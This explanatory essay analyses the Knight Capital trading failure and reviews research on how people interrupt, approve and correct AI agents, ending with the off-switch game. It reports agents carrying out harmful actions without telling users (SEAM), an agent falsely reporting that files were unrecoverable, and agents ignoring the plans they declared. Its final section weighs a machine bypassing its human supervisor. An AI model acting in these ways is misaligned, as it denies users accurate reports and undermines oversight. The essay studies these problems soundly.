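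Early reports put the loss at $440 million. Even that was more than the firm's $289 million revenue in the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reports that Knight came close to bankruptcy and survived on $400 million from a group of investors.

### How much of the loss came from the removal

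The SEC does not separate the loss caused by the removal from the loss caused by the original fault. It also does not give the time of the removal or the number of orders that reached each server. It is unclear whether the 212 parent orders include those that activated Power Peg on the seven servers. The SEC describes the 212 in one passage as having arrived before the market opened, but says in another that the removal caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate the old code.

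A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that every server running Power Peg traded at the same rate, and that staff removed the new code m minutes before the end of the 45 minutes. The seven servers' share of the unwanted trading would then be

7m / (45 + 7m)

The seven servers' share is 13 percent if the removal came one minute before the end, 44 percent if it came five minutes before and 70 percent if it came 15 minutes before. The real share was probably lower in each case, because these servers misbehaved only as new flagged orders reached them.

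Market data don't settle the question either. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compares that morning's trading on the New York Stock Exchange with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58 and was close to normal by 10:15. Either a fault spreading to more servers or a single faulty server could produce this rise. Trading is usually heaviest just after the opening, so a steady stream of faulty orders would stand out more as normal trading declined.

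The removal clearly made things worse, but how much worse is much less certain. The seven servers were working correctly until staff changed them, so the removal was an overcorrection. But doing nothing would have left the eighth server trading. The staff needed to take that server out of service or, if they could not identify it, disconnect the whole router.

### Why removing the new code seemed sensible

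Undoing the latest change, which engineers call a rollback, is often the right response. Knight had introduced new software for that morning's trading, and the trouble started at the opening. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) found that engineers handling an outage at an online marketplace first looked for a link to recent software changes. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers who see unexpected behaviour while installing software to "roll back first and diagnose afterward", because this restores service sooner.

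Rollbacks can also work. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that rollbacks resolved 15.2 percent of serious incidents at Microsoft, twice the share that engineers resolved by correcting the code. This figure counts only the repair that worked in each incident, so it doesn't show how often engineers tried a rollback that failed or made matters worse.

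A rollback works only if the older version is safe under present conditions. Knight's old code had been harmless in July because no orders carried the flag, but by 1 August customers were sending orders that did. The staff restored the old software, but to do so safely they would also have had to block the flagged orders. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, similarly warns that a rollback may be insufficient because it doesn't restore all of a system's stored data.

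The staff could have been more cautious by removing the new code from one server first and watching the result. That might have limited the damage to one additional server, provided they could tell that server's orders apart from the rest. The SEC does not say whether they changed all seven servers at once.

Installing the new code in stages had not exposed the fault, because the flagged orders did not arrive until 1 August. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* describes a similar problem at Google Cloud. Engineers installed faulty code region by region without incident, and a policy change activated it two weeks later.

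### What the engineers could not see

If the staff had known that the eighth server was missing the new code, they could have repaired that machine alone. Knowing what the old code would do with a flagged order would also have given them good reason to leave the other seven servers unchanged.

Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that contained a clue to the problem. They referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally didn't read them when they came in, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem later. Google warns in its guidance that people eventually ignore alerts sent by email.

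Knight's financial monitoring did not identify the source either. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but the monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports.

The engineers most likely removed the new code because they thought it was faulty, but this is an inference, since the SEC did not publish what they believed. The engineer John Allspaw lists this among many gaps in the SEC's order in his blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013). He asks what signals pointed the team towards a rollback, and what had made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. He points out that the SEC's job was to establish which rules Knight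 had broken, not to explain the accident.

Allspaw also objects to counterfactuals in accident reports, because describing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. In Knight's case, the counterfactual shows that the removal made matters worse, but not why the engineers chose it.

An independent investigation might have established their reasons. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman recommend that financial markets have an independent investigator, like the NTSB, that could examine failures without punishing anyone.

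### Minutes instead of seconds

Startle explains little here because the failure lasted far longer than a startle reaction. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that some Knight employees also alerted their managers within minutes, but nobody at the firm stopped the program for more than half an hour.

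The staff may still have been under severe stress, but unlike a driver who wrenches the wheel, they had time to form a theory and act on it, and the theory was wrong. More time to think would not necessarily have helped, because the system kept trading while they investigated, and losses averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Knight's router was also easier to stop than an aircraft, which someone has to keep flying. Disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' orders and left Knight with the shares it had already bought, but would have stopped the unwanted position from growing. Knight had not worked out in advance when to do this, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

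People may hesitate to stop a system because stopping has drawbacks too. Clearfield and colleagues argue that a rule requiring some firms to quote prices continuously discourages them from halting when they suspect a fault, though there is no evidence that the rule influenced Knight's staff. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which deliberately halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a technical problem. Allspaw and three colleagues called the halt a success, but a newspaper commentary called it unnecessary.

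Engineers at Google also made an outage worse while trying to fix it. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 in which a risky attempt to reduce the system's load set off further failures. They recommend matching the risk of a repair to the severity of the problem, testing recovery methods before an emergency, and having a simple way to undo or shut down whatever is causing the harm. Testing is the most relevant lesson for Knight, because a trial with one flagged order could have shown that the old version was unsafe.

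### Limits that work without a diagnosis

The SEC found missing or inadequate controls at every stage of the failure.

| Stage | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the code | No written procedure for SMARS | A check by a second technician |
| Sending orders | A price limit that did not cover the 212 orders | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
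| Building up positions | A $2 million limit on the account, with no automatic enforcement | A firm-wide limit that blocked further orders |
| Monitoring | A tool that relied on people watching it and did not display the limits | Automatic alerts |
| Responding | Technology staff working on the live system | Guidance on when to disconnect |

An automatic limit would have been especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the cause. Knight's final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed that limit in less than a second.

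Even a much looser limit would have prevented most of the damage. Suppose Knight had blocked new orders once its unwanted positions reached $200 million, or 3 percent of the final total. At a steady rate, the positions would have reached that limit in about 80 seconds, and a proportional loss would have been about $14 million. Trading probably grew more slowly at first, so the halt would have come later, but at the same position size. The limit would also have needed to count orders already on their way to the market, which Knight's existing position limits did not.

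However, an automatic limit can stop legitimate trading on an unusually busy day. Allspaw also argues that firms add many safeguards only after a surprise shows they need them, and that a regulator can easily call a control inadequate once it has failed. This is a fair warning about judging the exact level of a limit in hindsight. But the SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring automatic capital limits, and Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

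Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not broadly review its protection against erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the 2010 rule and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

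An early automatic halt would also have made the engineers' mistake far less costly. They could have removed the new code, seen the old code malfunction in a test, and put the new code back before the router resumed trading.

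## What happens when people interrupt AI agents

Most AI agents are easier to stop than Knight's trading system. A user who halts a coding agent may be left with some half-changed files, but nothing crashes and losses don't grow by the minute. Researchers have recorded thousands of interruptions and tested how well agents carry on afterwards, but they know much less about whether the interruptions helped.

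### What the user sees and can do

In each turn with a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it reports back. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People tire of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention. They can avoid the approval prompts by confining the agent to an isolated area or by turning the prompts off, though Anthropic considers turning them off unsafe in most situations.

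CowPilot, an AI agent that works in a web browser, highlights the click or text entry it proposes to make next. The user can let it proceed, pause it or take control.

| Intervention | What the user does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the agent partway through a turn | Finished changes stay in place and may not work without the missing ones |
| Correct | Sends new information and lets the agent continue | The agent may keep working from the old instruction |
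| Take over | Does the next steps by hand | The user may not know what the agent has already done |
| Undo | Restores an earlier version | The old version may no longer be safe, as at Knight, and restoring files does not recall a sent email |

### Interruptions in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public software projects. The developers had installed a tool that logged their requests and the agent's actions. The figures on interruptions come from the sessions that used Claude Code, about 69 percent of the total.

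Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. In 45.7 percent, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. They had little chance to interrupt many turns, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds.

In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The agent may have been testing the instructions it was about to write, though the interruption looks sensible. The log doesn't show whether it was, because the agent never finished.

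The agent's move from planning to acting was the last action before 14.7 percent of interruptions, though it made up only 0.1 percent of all actions. Stopping at that point causes little disruption because the agent has not yet carried out the plan. Some of these users may have just declined a plan they didn't like.

A language model also rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5 percent of sessions scored at least 50. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored between 2 and 15, and found two especially common patterns. In one, the user's interruption ended the session before the agent had produced anything meaningful. In the other, the agent did work unrelated to the request.

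The low scores do not show that the interruptions were mistakes. The researchers told the rating model to treat an abrupt stop as negative and to weigh the ending heavily, and a session that delivers nothing scores badly in any case. A user who stops an agent from overwriting a week of someone's work and then gives up would get roughly the same score as one who impatiently abandons an agent that was doing well. People are also more likely to interrupt an agent that is already failing, so the poor session may have caused the interruption.

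The dataset also leaves out some of the most informative sessions, because the log never reaches the public project if a developer discards everything the agent produced. These missing sessions may include both well-judged stops and wasteful ones.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. "Abandoned" means that the session failed and produced no code. Some novices may have given up on work that a more knowledgeable user could have rescued. But their sessions may also have had more serious problems, and Anthropic could not observe what happened outside the sessions.

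### How interruption changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents. New Claude Code users interrupted about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users about 9 percent. But experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. New users let it act without approval requests in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

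Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A higher interruption rate doesn't mean more intervention overall, because refusing an action at the approval stage is also an intervention. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who quit earlier.

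People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). In another 17 percent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they had already received enough help (7 percent), wanted to do the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed their requirements (5 percent). Unneeded stops seem most likely when the agent is slow, since supervisors may not be able to tell whether it is stuck or nearly finished.

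Anthropic also found that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite across all tasks, with questions in only about 3 percent of turns. Differences in the tasks and users may partly explain the conflicting results. Developers who publish their logs are unusual, and about 16 percent of the SWE-chat sessions came from the logging company's own project.

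### Why people step in on web tasks

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete a total of 400 web tasks with CowPilot, producing a dataset called CowCorpus. Each person did the same ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice. On average, people did 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose. However, the amount of human work is uncertain because the researchers also report a total of 1,476 human actions, about three times what these averages imply.

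People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or got stuck repeating itself. They also intervened when it ignored a condition such as "under $100", or when watching it made them realise they had left out a detail, like the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Sometimes they helped it through a difficult menu or a test meant to keep out bots.

A few users stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to reverse. They did this especially when repeating a task after an earlier failure. Stopping early can be wise, but it risks overcorrection, because the user may be reacting to the previous attempt and not to what the agent is doing now.

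Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles.

| Style | When the person intervened | How often the agent got control back |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Too few interventions to matter |
| Collaborative | Selectively and earlier in the task | High |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Medium |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Low |

The researchers counted control as returned if the agent took at least one more step after the intervention. When someone steps in to make the final click, the agent has no steps left to take, so the takeover style's low rate of returned control partly reflects how late people intervened. The styles are also tentative, because the researchers set the number of groups at four, with an average of five people in each.

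The study did not measure whether the interventions improved the results. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so they could leave out an attempt their intervention had spoiled.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that the agent could ask for help at those moments. On the test data, the best model caught 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Its overall accuracy of 85.3 percent was no better than always predicting no intervention, although an agent relying on that prediction would never ask for help. Sixteen people used an agent with this kind of prediction, and their average rating was 36.8 percent higher than the original agent's.

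The models learned from the interventions people made, helpful or not, so better ratings don't show that the agent asked at the right moments. If people tend to interrupt certain kinds of correct actions, an agent trained this way will learn to invite those interruptions.

### How agents continue after a change of instruction

An intervention can also fail because the agent handles it badly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks. They gave each agent a request that was incomplete, partly wrong or too restrictive. After it had taken 60 percent of the steps needed to finish that request, they sent a message that added, corrected or withdrew a detail.

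The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 percent of the tasks in which a message added a detail, usually within ten actions of that message. The weakest model completed about 23 percent.

An agent can leave a correction half done. In one case, a user had asked how walking to a university compared with driving there, and the agent had already entered a starting point on a map website. It then received a message to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the starting point on the page did not change, and the agent reported times for the old route. In a successful run, it changed the starting point, recalculated the route and answered. A user who read only the answer might not notice the mistake.

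Zou and colleagues also ran each task without the message. In 105 of 990 runs on tasks with an added detail, the six models met the full request without hearing that detail, so the message was unnecessary. When the agents did receive it, they failed 20 of those 105 tasks. The failure rate ranged from 1 in 22 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 in 14 for Mistral Large 3.

These 20 failures come close to measuring the harm of an unneeded interruption, but chance probably caused some of them. Agents often fail at a task they have completed before. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on part of its benchmark, the model Kimi-K2.6 solved about 29 percent of standard tasks on a single attempt and 46 percent at least once in six attempts. Zou and colleagues would have needed several uninterrupted runs of each task to separate the effect of the message from this variation.

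In another 271 runs, the message turned a failure into a success. This is unsurprising because the researchers designed every message to supply correct information the agent needed. Real users also send mistaken or pointless corrections, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how often interruptions help in practice.

DeskCraft tests agents on 538 desktop tasks, including video editing and 3D design. In 152 of them, a simulated user answers questions, interrupts or asks for changes. GPT-5.4 completed 27.6 percent of these interactive tasks and 31.6 percent of the standard ones. The gap does not measure the effect of interruption, because the researchers built the interactive tasks from medium and hard workflows. GPT-5.4 completed 40.7 percent of the medium standard tasks and 9.5 percent of the hard ones.

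GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did better when the user gave a concrete correction than when the user interrupted the work and the agent had to change its plan. Both did worst when they needed to ask for missing information, because they usually guessed and carried on. A supervisor may get better results from a specific correction than from a change of plan halfway through, though the tasks also differed across the three situations.

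The timing of an interruption matters even when an agent has no files or web pages to keep consistent. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they worked on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when new information arrived late. In most of the resulting errors, the model treated the update as doubtful and continued solving the original problem.

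It helped to add a short note stating that the update came from the user and that the model should revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the easier mathematics tests, but not on the harder mathematics or programming tests. With the note, updating the model partway through usually took less computation than restarting.

Wu and colleagues also asked models to hurry. On hard problems, some models then stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by up to 30 percent. A user who asks a slow agent to hurry could therefore make the result worse, even without stopping it.

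All these tests used models weaker than today's, so current agents probably succeed more often. It is still worth checking for the ways an agent can lose track of a changed instruction.

### When an incident counts as overcorrection

Suppose an agent deletes ten files, and the alarmed user restores last week's backup of the whole project, which erases several days of good work. The user has overcorrected, because restoring only the ten files would have been enough. To show this, an investigator would need to know what the agent changed, what the user did, and what was still intact before the restore.

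If an agent keeps deleting files after a user orders it to stop, the user intervened too weakly or too late but did not overcorrect, because the order did not make matters worse. Nor is it overcorrection when a user believes an agent's false report that nobody can recover the files. Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. The session scored 10 out of 100, but the corrections were ineffective rather than harmful.

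### Letting the same run continue

The studies of real users record what happened after people intervened, but not what the agent would have done otherwise. Zou and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, with artificial messages in place of real interruptions. A more direct study would copy the agent's whole working environment at the moment a real user steps in, including its files, open web pages and conversation so far. The user's own session would stop as requested. In separate copies, researchers would try the alternatives:

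- The agent receives the user's actual intervention.
- The agent continues undisturbed.
- The agent finishes its current turn and then receives the same information.
- The agent pauses and explains what it is doing, and the user decides again.

Delaying the information is important because an interruption often both stops the agent and gives it new information. If the agent does equally well when the information arrives later, the user could have waited, but if it deletes something in the meantime, the stop was necessary.

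The copies would need simulated versions of email, payments and other outside services, so that an agent left to continue couldn't do real harm. People who don't know which copy they are judging would compare the results with what the user wanted. They would consider whether the agent finished the task, whether it damaged other work, and how much of the user's time it took.

Each copy would also need several runs, because agents vary so much. If the success rate is about 50 percent and researchers run each alternative ten times, the standard error of the difference between two alternatives is

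√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 10) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. That is too imprecise to judge a single interruption, but averaging over 200 interruptions would reduce the error from this source to about 1.6 points. The researchers could then estimate how often stopping helps, and whether the answer depends on the user's experience or the reason for stopping.

The sample should include every interruption over a given period and random moments when nobody intervened. At some of these moments, a copy in which someone had stopped the agent would do better, which would show where users missed a needed intervention.

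## Showing an AI agent's plan before it acts

Some users interrupt an AI agent because they cannot tell what it will do next. Announcing its plan first could help, although in the driving experiments many people who heard the car's plan intervened anyway. An AI agent can usually wait for an answer, unlike a car approaching an obstacle, and the user can often rewrite its plan as well as accept or stop it.

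### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Example | Can the user object before the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start | The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a whole plan | Yes |
| Notice before each step | The research agent CowPilot highlights its next click | Yes, but only briefly unless the agent waits |
| Request for approval before risky steps | OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked before placing an order | Yes |
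| Running report | The general-purpose agent Manus narrates its work step by step | Only to later steps |

Researchers wrote these descriptions, and the products may have changed since. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers Devin, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers Operator. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes Manus and contrasts it with the code editor Cursor, which works almost silently until it has finished. A running report signals an agent's intent only if it includes what the agent will do next.

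### When users edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The six everyday tasks included exchanging currency, booking flights and setting an alarm. Three tasks came with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

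| Result | Neither | Checked actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Trust matched the plan's quality | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All tasks: correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
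| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

User involvement did not consistently change the overall success rate, because gains in some tasks offset losses in others. The currency plan put two trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second trade. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary, and some users who checked its actions caught the mistake.

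In the alarm task, users damaged a good plan. The request was for an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent proposed three steps:

1. Set an alarm for 7:30 am from Monday to Friday.
2. Cancel the Thursday alarm.
3. Set a new alarm for 8:00 pm on Thursday.

The agent set the right alarms 95 percent of the time when nobody intervened, but only 75 percent of the time when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran by itself. At 95 percent, about 12 more of the 61 people who could edit the plan would have had the right alarms. Among those whose plan had not become worse, 94 percent had the right alarms, so the edits explain almost all of the drop. This is unusually direct evidence that users of an AI agent overcorrect, because a comparison group left the same plan alone.

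He and colleagues do not report the individual edits, but a small change could break the plan. Deleting step 2 as redundant would leave two alarms on Thursday, and merging steps 2 and 3 would probably lose one of the two actions. Across all the tasks, people used the delete button 394 times, more often than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined.

Whether editing helps overall depends on how often the agent's plans are flawed. Let p be the share of flawed plans, r the share of those that users repair, and d the share of good plans that they spoil. Editing raises the success rate only if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which means

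p > d / (r + d)

In the group that only edited, r was about 10 percent in the currency task and d about 20 percent in the alarm task. At those rates, editing would raise the overall success rate only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. In the flight task, editing lowered success by only 6 percentage points, which would reduce the threshold to 38 percent. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. Better models should write fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer plans to repair and more good plans that their edits could spoil.

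Editing did not make people's trust more accurate either. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trusting a perfect plan or distrusting an imperfect one as accurate. In the two groups that could not edit, 89 and 80 percent trusted the currency plan, which failed every time. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look correct.

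However, this measure is too strict for some tasks. Without user involvement, the agent completed a credit card payment correctly 78 percent of the time from a plan the researchers graded as imperfect. People who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, but the study counted them as wrong.

Editing the plan also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and users who edited it were less confident in the plan than those who left everything to the agent.

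### Reports while the agent works

Kirmayr and colleagues tested a voice assistant with 45 people in a stationary car mock-up. The assistant handled requests such as finding a contact's address and planning a route with a charging stop. Each request took 26 or 45 seconds. One version said only that it was planning, then stayed silent until it gave the result. The other announced planned steps and intermediate results about every five seconds. Participants used both versions, with and without a simple simulated driving task.

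People rated the talking assistant as faster, although both versions took the same time. The difference in ratings was large, about one standard deviation. The gains in user experience (0.54 standard deviations) and trust (0.38) were smaller, and reported task load fell slightly (0.26).

All four measures are people's impressions. The researchers scripted the assistant's replies and timing, and they did not test whether the updates helped anyone catch a mistake. The updates also mixed intentions with results, so the study cannot show whether people valued the intentions or the results. It provides good evidence that people dislike silence, but little evidence about whether announcing a step prevents a bad intervention.

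In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also measured outcomes. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet in the background. The researchers made the agent introduce two errors in each column of 16 entries. Participants followed its work through an ordinary chat window, a small extra window with text summaries, or Sidekick. Sidekick added a screenshot and a colour that changed from green to red as problems built up. It also replayed the agent's recent actions when the user returned and spoke its reasoning aloud while the user watched.

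| Measure | Chat | Text summaries | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Spreadsheet score | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148 | 139 | 163 |

Sidekick users left significantly fewer errors than chat users, without doing worse at arithmetic or spending more time watching the agent. Their lead in total score could still be due to chance (p = 0.079). A wrong spreadsheet entry scored 15 points less than a correct one, so leaving 1.2 fewer errors accounted for 18 points of their 20-point lead on the spreadsheet.

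Participants also rated Sidekick as more helpful, but they did not trust it more than the other two displays or report a lower workload with it. If Chang and colleagues had measured only trust and workload, they would have missed the improvement in the work.

Sidekick mostly reports what has already happened, so the experiment is better evidence for making errors visible than for announcing intentions. It is also unclear which feature helped. Many participants praised the colours, but these changed only after more than three failed actions in a row, and the planted errors may often have been too isolated to trigger a change. The version with plain text summaries did no better than chat, and one participant thought its unchanging colour made everything seem fine.

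### What announcing intent can achieve

Announcing an action in advance should make it less surprising, but none of these experiments measured surprise or counted needless interruptions. The evidence that people can use the time to object is stronger. In the trip task, checking actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent.

Objections can be useful even when the user has misunderstood the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate users. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to read the terms and conditions to the end, and so avoided some traps without recognising them. On an honest website, the same caution would cause needless stops.

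The user can also compare the agent's actions with its stated plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

Agents do not reliably provide such a record. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-using agents on tasks in which the harm became apparent only from what was on the screen. Agents that went ahead with the harmful action hardly ever told the user about it. It would be safer for the surrounding software to trigger the signal, for instance whenever the agent tries to send a payment.

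### Why approval becomes a habit

Approval requests protect users only if users read them, and research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that these requests can cause the same fatigue as hospital alerts. One participant in He's study said of an AI's plans, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe having supervised an AI less carefully but did not necessarily notice at the time.

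Many requests also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking command to run a setup script, for example, permits whatever the script contains. Sometimes no description of a single action would be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs to judge an action may lie elsewhere, such as in the steps before it.

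Frequent requests also cause delay. Answering 200 prompts in a session at five seconds each takes almost 17 minutes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that confining Claude Code to an isolated area and automatically approving actions there reduced prompts by 84 percent. That reduction would leave 32 prompts, which would take less than three minutes to answer, but the approach works only if the user has set the area's boundaries correctly.

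Another option is to have a second AI model review the actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, found that this was often the only alternative to frequent prompts, and that users had little or no control over the second model.

Showing more information can overload people. Several agents display a written plan beside the live screen. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

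### Whether agents follow their plans

A user who approves a plan gains little if the agent then does something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models followed plans they had written for web, programming and simulated household tasks. Each model received its own plan and worked as usual, choosing one action at a time based on the latest result. The researchers checked whether the model completed every scorable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

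The agents kept to the plan in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They did so in 33 to 92 percent of runs with the shortest plans, but in at most 33 percent of runs with plans of more than ten steps. Some of these figures come from few runs, and the models (versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma) were not the strongest available.

This is a strict test, and an agent may have a good reason to deviate, such as finding a file in an unexpected place. But ignoring the plan seemed to hurt performance. When Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the plan's structure, success rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on a set of real software bugs.

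Agents also deviate from plans that people write for them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents fixed software bugs, most of them with instructions to follow a plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Agents that followed the plan more closely fixed more bugs, and repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance and success.

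They also found that a poor plan lowered performance more than having no plan, and that removing a standard step did harm even if the agent usually skipped it. A user who deletes a step that looks unnecessary may therefore make the result worse.

### Which actions need a signal

The case for a pause depends mainly on how hard the action is to undo. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, u the chance that the user notices, H the time needed to repair the damage and t the time the pause takes. The pause saves time on average if

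q·u·H > t

Suppose that 5 percent of an agent's file edits are wrong, the user spots half of those when asked to approve them, and undoing one takes two minutes. A request for approval then saves three seconds on average, less than the five seconds it takes to answer. If the agent wants to delete a folder that has no backup, the loss might be eight hours of work. Even if only 1 percent of such deletions are wrong, the request saves 144 seconds on average. It would still save 14 seconds if habit reduced the user's chance of noticing to 5 percent. This calculation leaves out the loss from blocking a correct action, which makes pauses for routine steps even less worthwhile.

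| Action | Suitable signal |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching, or edits the user can easily undo | A running report, without a pause |
| A long or ambiguous task | A short plan, with specific questions about unclear choices |
| Payments, messages, publication and permanent deletion | A request for approval that describes the effect |
| A departure from the approved plan | A notice, or a new request if the next action is hard to undo |

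No experiment has compared these four forms directly, so the table combines evidence from different studies. Kirmayr's participants wanted more detail when a request was new, ambiguous or important, and less once the assistant had proved reliable, which fits the table. Asking specific questions should also be safer than inviting users to edit the whole plan. In the alarm task, the agent could have asked whether the user meant eight in the evening and left the three steps unchanged.

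## When a machine should defer to a human who may be wrong

When a machine asks for approval, the decision passes to a person who may reject a good action or approve a bad one. If the person makes such mistakes often enough, the machine would do better on average by not asking. But a machine that can decide when to bypass its supervisor is harder to stop when its own judgement is wrong.

### The off-switch game

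Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice in a mathematical model with one human and one robot. The robot's program aims at whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good a proposed action would be. Let U be the action's value to the human, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
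- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

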